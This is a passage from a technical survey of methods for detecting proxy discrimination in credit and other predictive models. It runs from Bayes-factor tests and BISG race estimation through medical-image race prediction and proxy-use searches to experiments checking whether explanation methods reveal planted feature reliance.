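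The lender chooses B, and this choice can easily decide the result. Sharma suggests setting it by reference to features that the industry already accepts, such as credit scores, and cites interviews in which practitioners complained that regulators had given them no concrete metrics. Sharma also recommends comparing T with the lower end of a confidence interval, because the largest of several estimated shares tends to be too high by chance. For the flag, the lower end is about 0.92, so the flag would escape detection at a Bayes factor of 20, but not at 10, where the threshold is 0.909.

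Sharma also considers a narrower definition from the US Federal Reserve, under which a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome purely through its association with the group. The flag would qualify if the lender's model imitated loan officers who had turned women away, since the flag would predict refusals only because most people who have it are women. Sharma objects that this definition depends on the prediction task, so the same feature could be a proxy in one model and not in another.

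To compare the maximum with the usual averages, Sharma generated 10,000 artificial records, with 20% of people in the protected group, and gave each feature a known Bayes factor in its most revealing region. With a factor of 40, the results were:

| How the feature reveals the group | Largest share | Correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily, as its value rises | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| In one pocket near the middle of its range | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
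| Through one value that 1% of people have | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.51 |

The Taiwanese credit data scored an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.65 for gender, where guessing scores 0.5. The feature with a pocket has almost no correlation with group membership because members and non-members have nearly the same average value. The test did less well near its threshold. When the true Bayes factor was 19, the value the test required, the largest share averaged between 0.74 and 0.81 for the three features, below the threshold of 0.826.

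On the Adult data, the test identified "husband" and "wife" as proxies for sex, and several countries of birth as proxies for race. Ranking the countries by mutual information would have misled a reviewer, because the United States had the highest mutual information with being Asian or Pacific Islander, above China, India and Vietnam. It ranked first because so many people in the data were born there and only 1% of those people belong to that group. The test found no proxy for being White. White people make up 85.5% of the data, so the people with a given value would have to be 99.1% White for that value to count as a proxy.

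### Adjusting a proxy instead of deleting it

Lenders usually delete a feature they identify as a proxy, losing whatever accuracy it added to their predictions. Sharma proposes adjusting the feature instead. A long credit history, for example, may help predict repayment but also reveal that an applicant is older, so a lender might cap the recorded length. The general method adds to each person's value a correction computed from that person's other features. Training searches for corrections that minimize the largest group share without changing the values more than necessary. The method needs data on the protected attribute only during training.

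On artificial data, the adjuster cut the largest share by 35% to 72%, and every feature that had counted as a proxy stopped doing so. Strongly predictive features kept 68% to 90% of their contribution to accuracy. Sharma also tested the adjuster on California census data, using a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. People who chose the category "some other race" made up 12% of the data but 29% of those without a high-school diploma. One version of the adjuster reduced the 29% to 16% and kept about three quarters of education's contribution to the model's accuracy. Sharma set the Bayes factor at 3 for this demonstration. At 19, the value used elsewhere in the paper, education would not have counted as a proxy.

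A more basic weakness of the adjuster is that the lender's model also receives the features that determine the correction, so a flexible enough model could work out the correction and subtract it. Together, the inputs therefore reveal as much about the group as before. Sharma acknowledges that the framework covers only simple proxies. Upstart, Sharma's employer, funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods, so it has a commercial interest in the idea that lenders can keep such features.

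### When the lender has to estimate race

These calculations require data on who belongs to which group, and lenders rarely have that information about race. They usually estimate it using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which starts from the racial makeup of people with the applicant's surname and updates it using the applicant's address. Suppose 20% of people with a surname belong to some group, so the odds are 1 to 4. If members of the group are four times as likely as other people to live in the applicant's neighborhood, the odds become even, and the lender records a probability of 50%. A newer version also uses first names.

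Estimates like these make proxies look weaker than they are. Suppose our lender had to estimate sex from first names and gave every woman a 0.9 probability of being female and every man 0.1. The estimated share of women among people with the flag would be (200 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1) / 210, or 0.862, which is below the 0.952 threshold. Sharma corrects for this by applying the same calculation to the threshold, which lowers it to 0.862 as well.

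The correction can be large for small groups. If members of the 3% group get an average probability of 0.5 and everyone else gets 0.015, the threshold falls from 0.382 to about 0.20. To measure these averages, the lender needs a sample of people whose group it knows.

The remedy also assumes that, within each group, errors in the estimates are unrelated to the feature being tested. This is false for ZIP codes, because BISG uses addresses to make its estimates. A lender that relies on BISG therefore cannot test ZIP codes this way, though they are among the most familiar suspected proxies.

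### Predicting the attribute from all the inputs

Checking features one at a time will miss the boys' school. An auditor who thinks of the school's history can add a variable for having attended before the change, but nobody can anticipate every combination. Weerts and colleagues therefore suggest training a model to predict the protected attribute from a whole set of inputs and using its accuracy as the measure of capacity. They recommend the same type of model as the one that makes the decisions, so that it can pick up the same kinds of patterns.

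Navya and colleagues got their 0.65 this way. It was the best result from twelve versions, which combined two types of model, three ways of balancing the data, and inputs with or without personal details. The financial data alone presumably reveal less, since adding personal details improved the result.

Very different data can produce an AUC of 0.65. The data might contain a score that follows a bell curve in each sex, with averages about half a standard deviation apart. With equal numbers of women and men, the best guess about a customer's sex would then be right about 61% of the time, and the data would reveal little about anyone. The same AUC could also come from a value that 30% of women and no men have, in data that is otherwise uninformative about sex. A model could then identify those women with certainty. The college flag on its own has an AUC of only 0.69.

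So 0.65 is weak evidence of a problem, but it doesn't rule one out. An auditor could learn more by ranking customers by their predicted chance of being a woman and checking what share of those at the top are women. This amounts to applying Sharma's maximum to all the inputs at once.

A low score can also mean that the auditor's model was too simple or had the wrong inputs. Even a few ordinary measurements can partly reveal race. *Bias in vital signs?* reports an AUC of 0.74 for telling Black patients from White patients using only their vital signs, and 0.78 among patients matched exactly on age.

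### Race in medical images

Medical scans can be a hidden proxy for race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, a task radiologists generally believe to be almost impossible. The networks achieved an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays and also did well on images from hospitals that had supplied none of their training data.

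The researchers then tried to find out which feature was responsible. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses reached 0.61 at most. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65, compared with more than 0.95 for the images. One ninth of an image was usually enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image. Networks could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

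Explanations did not help much either. The team used saliency maps, a form of feature attribution that highlights the parts of an image that most influence the output. When they covered the highlighted parts, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above, and no region was consistently important. An auditor can question a lender's use of a college flag, but here no one could name a feature to question.

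Later research has found some likely reasons that classifiers can predict race from medical images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reviews work showing that a count of the pixels at each brightness can partly predict race, and that technical settings such as the angle of the X-ray contribute a lot. *RadDiff* (2026), which looked for describable differences between X-rays of White and Asian patients, concludes that non-biological confounders largely drive the predictions. In heart scans, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that the networks responded most to areas outside the heart, such as fat under the skin and image artefacts.

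*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* casts doubt on how general the original result is. Its networks predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart but predicted race much less accurately, and the race predictions did not generalize well to another institution.

It now seems possible to name some of the cues that reveal race in X-rays, but removing them is still difficult because they are spread across the whole image. Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to the lungs before training networks to diagnose disease. On images from a different hospital system, cropping reduced the AUC for recovering race from these networks only from 0.62 to 0.59, with almost no loss of diagnostic accuracy. On images from the original source, the AUC did not fall at all.

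### Capacity without use

Gichoya and colleagues wrote that diagnostic models appear to use their ability to recognize race. Their evidence included a test in which researchers take a network trained to detect disease, replace its final layer, and train only the new layer to predict race. If the new layer can predict race, the network's internal values must contain information about race.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, showed that this test can give a positive result even for a network that could not have learned to diagnose patients by race. On one large X-ray dataset, predicting race from the features of a disease-detection network gave an AUC of 0.78 to 0.80. The AUC was 0.77 to 0.79 with a network trained only on everyday photographs, and 0.67 to 0.75 with an untrained network with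 random weights. Glocker and colleagues compare the test to a medical test that catches every case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

MIT News (2024) reported that the imaging models that predict demographics most accurately also have the largest gaps in performance between groups, which suggests that some of them may be using demographic shortcuts. But *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* found that, in a model that reads pathology reports, only a few internal values mattered both for predicting race and for locating the cancer. Removing those values hardly changed the model's accuracy or fairness.

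Weerts and colleagues point out that a model may ignore an input that reveals a protected group, because the input does not help predict the target or because other inputs are more informative. A lender would have such a model if it kept the college flag on file but approved applicants based on income alone.

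## Tests of whether a model uses a proxy

To tell whether a model uses a proxy, an auditor needs evidence about the model as well as about the applicants. Weerts and colleagues note that in a readable formula, the weight on the proxy is that evidence. With a more complex model, the auditor has to change the proxy and see whether the predictions change. But a model can also build a proxy internally by combining inputs that look harmless individually, leaving no single input to change.

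*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) proposed a definition that covers both cases. A model uses a proxy for sex if some component is strongly associated with sex and influences the model's decision. A component can be a single input, the decision itself, or any intermediate result the model computes between them.

### Two measures and a search

The measure of association between a component X and the protected attribute Z is

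association = 1 − [ H(X | Z) + H(Z | X) ] / H(X, Z)

where H(X, Z) is the total uncertainty about the pair, and H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once one knows Z. The result is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For the flag and sex, in bits, it is 1 − (0.556 + 0.815) / 1.556, or 0.12.

A component's influence is the probability that a decision changes when we replace an applicant's value for that component with another random applicant's value. Under Rule P, the flag affects decisions only for the 70% of applicants with sufficient income. Two random applicants differ in the flag with probability 2 × 0.21 × 0.79, or 0.33, so the flag's influence is 0.7 × 0.33, or 0.23. Rule N does not use the flag, so the flag's influence there is 0.

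The search goes through every component of the model, computes both measures, and reports the components that exceed a threshold for each. These are the values for the two rules, each in its own population:

| Component | Association with sex | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Rule P: income | 0 | 0.33 |
| Rule P: flag | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Rule P: the whole rule | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Rule N: income, which is the whole rule | 0.03 | 0.49 |

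The two rules look the same from the outside. Only the search inside Rule P finds a component more strongly associated with sex than the decisions are. With both thresholds at 0.1, the search returns only the flag. With the association threshold at 0.02, it also returns income under Rule N.

A person then has to judge whether each reported use is acceptable. Datta and colleagues call this person a normative judgment oracle but say little about how the oracle should decide. Their companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), gives some examples. One model used short study time, a proxy for drinking alcohol, to predict students' grades. The researchers accepted this because study time is clearly relevant to grades. They were more doubtful about a model for targeting credit card advertisements that treated people with more children less favorably, because the number of children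 was a proxy for health.

If the answer is no, the software can repair the model by replacing a component with a constant. Always setting the flag to "no" makes Rule P approve everyone with sufficient income, 350 women and 350 men. Deleting the offending input and retraining is less reliable. In the companion paper, an income model trained on the Adult census data used relationship status as a proxy for marital status. After the researchers removed the relationship status column, the new model contained another proxy for marital status that combined age, sex and capital losses.

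The measure of association works in both directions because most models would fail a one-way test. With enough inputs, one can predict almost any protected attribute from all of them together. However, the two-way measure is weak at detecting proxies that depend on rare values. Suppose that 50 women and no men had the flag. Rule P would then refuse about 35 women with sufficient income because of the flag, but the flag would score 0.04 for association and 0.07 for influence, so it would pass at thresholds of 0.1.

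The method also needs full access to the model's code, along with data on the protected attribute. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition that looks only at a model's outputs can meet four reasonable requirements:

- A model that relies on sex directly counts as using it.
- It still counts if an exact formula for sex, computed from other inputs, takes the place of sex.
- Adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
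- Inputs that are independent of sex cannot amount to using it.

Their definition depends on how the model is written, so two programs that make identical decisions can get different verdicts. They assume a cooperative developer and say a determined one could defeat the search.

The software handled decision trees, rule lists, random forests and linear models, but not deep neural networks. It can also miss many weak proxies that are influential only together. In a logistic regression, the number of components to check grows exponentially with the size of the model.

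### Weighted combinations in linear models

Linear models are so common in lending and insurance that a faster search for them is useful. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, developed one that takes less than a second. For a regression with inputs X and weights β, they define a component as any sum that includes some fraction of each weighted input:

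α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every α between 0 and 1

Fractions of inputs matter because part of one input can cancel the noise in another. Suppose a score is the sum of two inputs, where the first is sex, coded as 1 or 0, plus random noise, and the second is the same noise times minus two. The score is then sex minus the noise, which is only a noisy measure of sex, but the first input plus half of the second equals sex exactly.

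Association here is the squared correlation with the protected attribute, and influence is the component's variance divided by the variance of the model's output. If Rule P's score is income minus flag, the flag term has an association of 0.22 and an influence of 0.44. The whole score has an association of only 0.10.

The search is for the most influential component whose association reaches a chosen level. An exact search does not always finish. A faster approximation never misses a proxy, but it overestimates influence, which causes false alarms. Yeom and colleagues tried both on data about 290,085 people whom the Chicago police had scored for their risk of being involved in a shooting. They did not have the police model, so they trained a linear one that explained about 80% of the variation in its scores. Among components whose association with race was at least 0.03, the exact search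 found a maximum influence of 0.11, while the approximation gave 0.38. An auditor who relied on the approximation and set the influence threshold at 0.2 would have wrongly suspected a proxy.

Yeom and colleagues also let the auditor exempt one input whose use is justified. A component is exempt if it would not be a proxy without the justified input and is not much more closely associated with race than that input alone. The second condition is needed because adding a harmless-looking input to the justified one can strengthen the association with race. When they exempted gang membership in the Chicago model, every remaining component had an association with race below 0.033, so gang membership accounted for much of the proxy use.

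A second model predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities from 90 inputs. The protected attribute was the difference between the percentages of Black and White residents. The input most closely related to it had an association of 0.73, but a combination of 58 inputs had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. Exempting any one input made little difference because others contained nearly the same information.

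One component of the crime model had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, meaning that it varied 14.5 times as much as the model's predictions. This is possible because the rest of the model cancels most of this variation. Yeom and colleagues count the component as a proxy, but that is debatable because a real-world change in it might have little effect on the predictions, as in Tschantz's example of two inputs that cancel out.

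### Removing the information from the other inputs

An outside auditor who can run a model but not inspect its internals can use the method in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016). The auditor changes the other inputs just enough that they no longer predict the protected attribute, then runs the same model on the altered data without retraining it. The loss of accuracy is taken as the attribute's indirect influence.

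For a numerical input, the procedure moves the values for women and for men toward a common distribution, keeping each person's rank within their group. For a yes/no input, it gives both groups the same share of yeses. In the running example, it takes the flag from 95 women and gives it to 95 men, so that 105 people of each sex have it.

To test the method, Adler and colleagues built data in which one column, B, was exactly twice another, A. A decision tree trained on the data split only once, on A. An earlier method, which randomizes columns, correctly showed that the tree did not use B. When the new method removed the information in B from the other columns, only 53% of the tree's predictions stayed the same. On the Adult data, removing information about sex changed 13% of a decision tree's predictions, and removing information about race changed 8%. The earlier method showed essentially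 no effect for either.

The method gives the wrong result for both lending rules. Suppose, as before, that exactly the people with sufficient income would repay. Rule P wrongly refuses 147 of them. After the procedure spreads the flag evenly, Rule P still wrongly refuses 147 people, now half women and half men. Its accuracy stays at 85.3%, so the measured influence of sex is zero. In the second population, the procedure equalizes income, and Rule N's accuracy drops from 100% to 86.5%. The audit would therefore pass Rule P, which uses the forbidden flag, and fail Rule N, which uses income.

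Adler and colleagues also propose counting how many of the model's predictions change, after the accuracy version gave an erratic ranking on a German credit dataset of 1,000 people. Counting changes is better here because it detects Rule P's use of the flag. But it gives similar results for Rule P (13.3%) and Rule N (13.5%), because it combines every route by which sex could affect a decision, permitted or not.

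The procedure also adjusts the other inputs one at a time, so it may not remove information that only a combination of inputs reveals. In the earlier example of the boys' school that began admitting girls, it would adjust attendance and age separately, and the two together could still reveal as much as before.

### A surrogate that includes the protected attribute

Sometimes the auditor cannot run the model and has only a table of past cases with their scores. Tan and colleagues, whose surrogate recovered the weights of a known police rule, recommend including race and sex in the table even if the original model never received them. They reason that including these columns gathers any bias in one place instead of spreading it over all the inputs correlated with race and sex, where it is harder to see.

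One test is to train two models of a type that lets you plot how much each feature adds to the score. One imitates the original model's scores, and the other predicts the real outcomes. If the first assigns a group a higher risk than the second does, the original model may be treating that group more harshly than the outcomes justify.

A check on the Chicago police score used a table of 16 features, eight of which the police said they used. The surrogate gave weight to those eight and essentially none to the others, which included race and sex. The outcome model did give weight to the unused features, so they contained information the police model could have used.

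The results were less clear for COMPAS, a commercial score that some US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The surrogate assigned higher risk to African Americans, and lower risk to White defendants, than the outcome model did. But its predictions differed from the actual COMPAS scores by about 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and more complex models did no better. Adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.00 to 1.98, which suggests that the data lacked features that COMPAS uses.

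Missing features are a serious problem for this approach. If the auditor's table for Rule P contains sex and income but not the flag, then in the surrogate, being a woman will lower the chance of approval by 26.6 percentage points. If the table for Rule N lacks income, the drop will be 27 points. The auditor would see nearly the same sex effect in both cases and could not tell where it came from.

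Tan and colleagues offer a test for missing features. If a missing feature affects both the scores and the outcomes, the model that predicts scores and the model that predicts outcomes should tend to make their largest errors on the same people. The correlation between their errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and indistinguishable from zero for LendingClub loans. But the test detects only features that also help to predict the outcome. It would miss a flag that lowers scores but is unrelated to repayment, which is probably the kind of feature an auditor most wants to find.

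When the table is complete, a surrogate for Rule P that has sex, income and the flag will give sex no weight, because sex adds nothing once the other two are known. The resulting flat line for sex shows only that the model treats women and men with identical files alike, so the auditor still has to look at the weight on the flag. Tan and colleagues suggest that a flat line for race or sex shows an absence of bias even in models that never received those attributes, but that conclusion would be wrong for Rule P.

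### Facts that guarantee a decision

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of facts about a person that guarantees the decision, whatever the person's other features are. Under Rule P, either the flag or too little income guarantees refusal. Approval requires both sufficient income and no flag. To find such an explanation, the software starts with everything in the applicant's file and tries dropping one fact at a time. It puts a fact back if some possible applicant who shares the remaining facts would get a different decision.

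*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) combines these explanations with background knowledge, meaning constraints that all real people satisfy. Its example uses a simplified version of the German credit data with ten yes/no features, in which no woman is both single and borrowing to buy a car. The model rates an applicant called Yahya as a good risk, and his explanation consists of five facts, including that he is single and wants a car. His sex is not one of the five, but only men can satisfy them all. Sonna and Grastien call such an explanation a factor of proxy discrimination.

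They then ask whether a woman of comparable aptitude would get the same rating. Aptitude is whatever ought to determine the rating, and they assume that different recorded facts can indicate it for women and men. They look for a counterpart to Yahya's explanation that keeps his age, savings and loan duration but replaces the facts that reveal his sex. They find one for a woman who is not single, and the model rates her as a good risk too. They conclude that the decision relies on a proxy but is fair.

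This conclusion depends on the claim that a single man buying a car and a woman who is not single are equally creditworthy if they match on the other three facts. That claim comes from the researchers' mapping between the groups, and two people who disagreed about the mapping could reach opposite conclusions. The paper is a proof of concept with two example applicants and a very small neural network that the researchers translated into logic.

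A more practical weakness is that the test requires certainty. In the running example, ten men have the college flag, so the flag does not prove that an applicant is a woman, and the test would find no proxy discrimination in Rule P. If those ten men did not have the flag, the test would find proxy discrimination. Real proxies for sex or race are seldom perfect. A constraint learned from 1,000 records may also fail to hold for the next applicant.

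Constraints between features can make it hard to tell whether a rule depends on sex. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, describe a company that allows people to work from home if they have recently taken parental leave, except part-timers who took leave both before and after the birth. The rule does not mention sex, but the exception can apply only to women, because the company requires women who give birth to take both kinds of leave and does not let part-time men take both.

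Cooper and Bousdira propose calling a decision fair if at least one explanation for it avoids protected features and no broader explanation makes that one redundant. The company's rule fails this test because the broadest explanation for refusing a part-time mother is that she is a woman who works part-time. Conversely, a rule that gives a bonus to men who meet their goals and to women who meet their goals appears to use sex, but it depends only on whether the goals are met.

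Checking a whole classifier in this way can take far more computation than checking that sex alone never changes a decision, which a standard logic solver can do in one call. The simpler check is enough if no constraint links protected features to the others, but lending classifiers are audited because such links exist.

### Proxies that also predict repayment

None of these methods settles what to do about an input that reveals the group and also predicts repayment. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes Barocas and Selbst's observation that criteria relevant to a rational decision can "also happen to serve as reliable proxies for class membership." Its example is a bank whose model learns that people in one postal code often default. If the postal code correlates with a particular racial origin, refusing them loans harms people of that origin,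 even if the prediction is accurate.

Suppose women repay 60% of the time and men 80%, and the college flag makes no difference within either sex. Most people with the flag are women, so people with the flag repay about 61% of the time, compared with 72% for everyone else. Now suppose instead that people with the flag repay 61% of the time and others 72%, among women and men alike. A lender that does not record sex sees the same repayment rates in both cases and would give the flag the same weight. The method of Datta and colleagues also gives the same answer in both, because neither of its measures takes repayment into account.

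Some legal scholars would treat the cases differently. Prince and Schwarcz require what Tschantz, in comparing definitions, calls "capacity induced" use, meaning that the model uses the feature because the feature reveals the group. The flag meets this definition in the first case, where it predicts repayment only by indicating sex, but not in the second. On this view, the forbidden part of a feature's influence is the part that disappears when one compares women only with women and men only with men.

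One could try to measure that part by adding sex to the training data and seeing whether the model still gives weight to the flag. But Tschantz notes that some learning methods, such as ridge regression, spread weight over all the inputs that correlate with the outcome, so the flag could keep some weight even in the first case. Comparing repayment rates within each sex avoids this problem, but the lender needs to know applicants' sex and have repayment records for people with the flag, whom Rule P always refuses.

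The within-group comparison seems the most sensible test when a feature does some of both, but it does not resolve every case. Graduates of the flagged colleges might repay less often because they work in occupations that pay badly, and the pay might be bad because mostly women work in them. The flag would then predict repayment within each sex, even though its predictive value came from unequal treatment. Some researchers call a feature a "resolving variable" if a protected attribute affects it in an acceptable way. Cooper and Bousdira leave the choice of such variables to experts in each field.

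It also matters who decides which proxies are justified. Sharma notes an argument that lenders need not adopt a less discriminatory model if it fails to meet their "business objective," however they define it. If lenders also decide which proxies are justified, an audit that finds proxy use may not lead to any change.

Even researchers who build these tests can excuse a proxy too quickly. Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree on 125 Japanese credit applications without using gender. The tree first split applicants by whether they were jobless, and this split was more closely associated with gender (0.020) than the tree's decisions were (0.005). The researchers suggest that business necessity could excuse the split because joblessness bears on creditworthiness. But the expert rules supplied with the data include one that denies credit to jobless, unmarried women, so the tree may rely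 on joblessness partly because of that rule. The data also records who received credit but not who repaid it, so it cannot show how much joblessness matters to a lender.

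## Experiments on models built to rely on a known feature

An auditor who examines a real credit model does not know in advance which features it relies on. If SHAP ranks the college flag low, the model may not use the flag, or SHAP may have failed to detect that it does. Researchers therefore build models that rely on a known feature, which is called planted reliance, and check whether explanations reveal it.

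### How such a test works

Suppose an experimenter trains 100 models to imitate Rule P and another 100 to approve everyone with sufficient income. All 200 models receive the flag as an input, so the list of inputs doesn't show which models rely on it. To confirm that only the first set does, the experimenter switches the flag while holding income fixed. This should change the decision for 70% of applicants under the first set of models and for none under the second. An auditor who doesn't know which models are faulty or which input to suspect then gets explanations of each model and judges whether it is faulty.

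The score has to count false alarms as well as detections. An auditor that catches 80% of faulty models but wrongly accuses 20% of clean ones may not be accurate enough in practice, where faults could be rarer than in the experiments. If one lender in ten used a forbidden feature, only 31% of the auditor's accusations would be correct.

The clean models matter most when a proxy is present but unused. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) tests this case with artificial data that includes an input whose correlation with a protected attribute the experimenters raise from 0 to 1. In one version, the model learns to use that input. In the control, the outcome depends only on two other inputs, so the model has no reason to use the proxy, however closely it tracks the attribute. An audit method that raises an alarm in the control is responding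 to the input's potential as a proxy rather than to the model's use of it.

Most published experiments leave out the blind auditor and measure how closely an explanation matches the known answer.

### Making sure the model uses the planted feature

A model may not use an inserted feature if it can do just as well with the inputs it already had. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) found this flaw in an earlier experiment that gave dogs and birds different backgrounds. A network trained on those pictures could classify them accurately from the animal alone, the background alone, or both, so we can't assume that a correct explanation would highlight only the background.

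Their remedy is to weaken the original inputs first. They keep each case's true label with probability r and flip it otherwise. On average, a model that relies only on the original inputs can then be right at most

max(r, 1 − r)

of the time. Next they insert a feature that matches the altered labels. A model that clearly beats the limit must be using the insertion.

With loan data, an experimenter could label each applicant "repaid" or "defaulted" by coin toss, then add the flag to everyone labeled "defaulted". Income would no longer predict the label, so a model that ignored the flag would have an expected accuracy of 50%. On 200 test cases, it would have about a 0.3% chance of reaching 60%.

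Zhou and colleagues used photographs of bird species that are easy to confuse. They assigned the labels at random and altered the images in one class with a watermark, blur, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. Of 100 networks, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%, so they depended almost entirely on the altered regions. A correct attribution would put nearly all its weight there, but none of the five methods did so consistently. SHAP did best, with 69% of its attribution on the altered regions. These regions covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have scored 40%.

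The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although a network can rely on either. Making a feature more visible did not reliably improve detection, except for SHAP on watermarks.

They also varied r, a measure of how well the original image still predicted the label. For a perfect model, the definition of Shapley values implies that the inserted feature should get at least 1.5 − r of the total attribution, or 80% when r is 0.7. SHAP's attribution to the inserted feature fell as r rose, as it should, only when that feature was a watermark.

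The results for text were worse. In beer reviews, the experimenters changed every article to "the" for one label and "a" for the other, and their models reached 97% accuracy. Some researchers read attention weights as explanations of language networks. Over 11 training runs, the articles received an average of 10.3% of the attention weight and made up 7.9% of the words.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before any real audit, auditors train a model that must use a known feature and check whether the chosen explanation method highlights that feature. This seems like good advice for lenders, who can train many credit models quickly.

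A model can reach high accuracy without using every feature the experimenters planted. In *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), objects at the center and edge of the images both indicated the label, and a trained network reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the objects at the center. A test that assumed the network used both would have penalized an attribution method for correctly giving the center no credit. Exceeding the accuracy limit proves only that the model uses something within the altered region. For example, if an experimenter planted both the college flag and the campus account, a model could exceed the limit by using either one.

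Zhang and colleagues set the network's weights by hand. Their main network counts the pixels of certain colors, and each of those pixels matters equally, so they know the correct attribution exactly. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often got the direction of their influence wrong. In lending, this error could make a flag that counts against applicants appear to help them.

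Integrated Gradients failed the test when it compared each image with pure black, a common default, but passed when it used the true background, a very dark gray. An auditor of a credit model would have to choose a reference applicant instead, with no equivalent of the true background to guide the choice.

Experiments with the hand-built network also exposed a problem with a popular way of grading explanations, in which experimenters add or remove highlighted pixels and observe how the output changes. One such test's ranking of explanation methods had a correlation of 0.02 with the true ranking when the network behaved unpredictably on unfamiliar colors, compared with 0.42 when it did not. Changing an input to confirm that a model relies on a planted feature could mislead for the same reason, if the changed input is unlike any in the training data. Setting weights by hand avoids uncertainty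 about what a network has learned, but such a network may not behave much like a trained one. Zhang and colleagues tested only image networks.

### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied cases where the auditor does not know what to look for. They trained networks to judge bone age from children's hand X-rays, to grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and to name dog breeds. In each task, they added a signal (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

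To confirm that a network relied on the planted signal, they added the signal to images that the network had not assigned to the class linked to the signal. They then measured the share of these images that the network now assigned to that class, which they call the spurious score. They counted a network as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as clean if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals in every class.

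Rule P would score 1 on this test, because adding the flag to any of the 553 approved applicants leads to a refusal. The income-only rule would score 0. However, the cut-offs miss weaker reliance, so a model that refused 9% of the approved applicants (about 50 people) once they had the flag would count as clean.

Adebayo and colleagues then compared explanations in three ways:

- **Known signal:** how closely a faulty network's explanation of an image with the signal matches an ideal one that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
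- **Unknown signal:** how similar the explanations from faulty and clean networks are for images without the signal. A high value is bad, because an auditor who looks only at ordinary images would notice nothing.
- **False alarm:** how similar the explanations from faulty and clean networks are for images with the signal. A high value is bad, because the clean network looks guilty too.

The researchers rated the visual similarity of saliency maps on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. In the hand X-ray results below, "gradient methods" covers plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image) and Integrated Gradients. Guided backpropagation is a variant that keeps only positive signals as it traces the output back to the pixels.

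| Measure | Tag, gradient methods | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, gradient methods | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Unknown signal | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

The maps located the tag reasonably well when it was in the image, but they did not locate the blur. Even someone who knew about the blur and chose blurred images to examine would have learned very little from the maps.

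Even the success with the tag is less useful than it looks, because the maps also highlighted the tag for networks that ignored it. On tagged hand X-rays, maps of clean networks had similarity scores of 0.46 to 0.61 when compared with the ideal map for a faulty network. On dog photographs, plain gradients matched that ideal more closely for clean networks (0.76) than for faulty ones (0.71). An auditor who flagged every network whose map highlighted the tag would flag many clean ones.

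Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not alert an auditor to an unknown tag, but their similarity scores clearly support this only for guided backpropagation, which scored 0.75. The gradient maps of faulty and clean networks had a similarity of 0.37 on ordinary images, which is weak by the paper's own scale, so those maps did differ. This score alone is not enough to tell whether the planted tag caused the difference, because two clean networks trained from different starting points may also produce different maps.

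When the auditor supplied the tag, stripes and blur as concepts, the concept-based method TCAV revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes but had trouble with blur. It was less prone to false alarms than the maps. When the auditor tested only medically sensible concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the scores of faulty and clean networks did not differ significantly. Software that finds candidate concepts by cutting images into segments isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

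The last type of explanation ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. If a network was faulty, more of the top-ranked images for a tagged X-ray also had tags. But an auditor would have to choose a tagged X-ray and then notice what the training images had in common.

### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants saw a saliency map, concept scores, influential training images or only the predictions, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

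| Explanation | Clean model, not told | Clean model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who knew what to look for and had concept scores rejected the faulty model. Those who received a warning but no explanation rated the faulty model 4 and the clean one 3, so the warning alone did not help.

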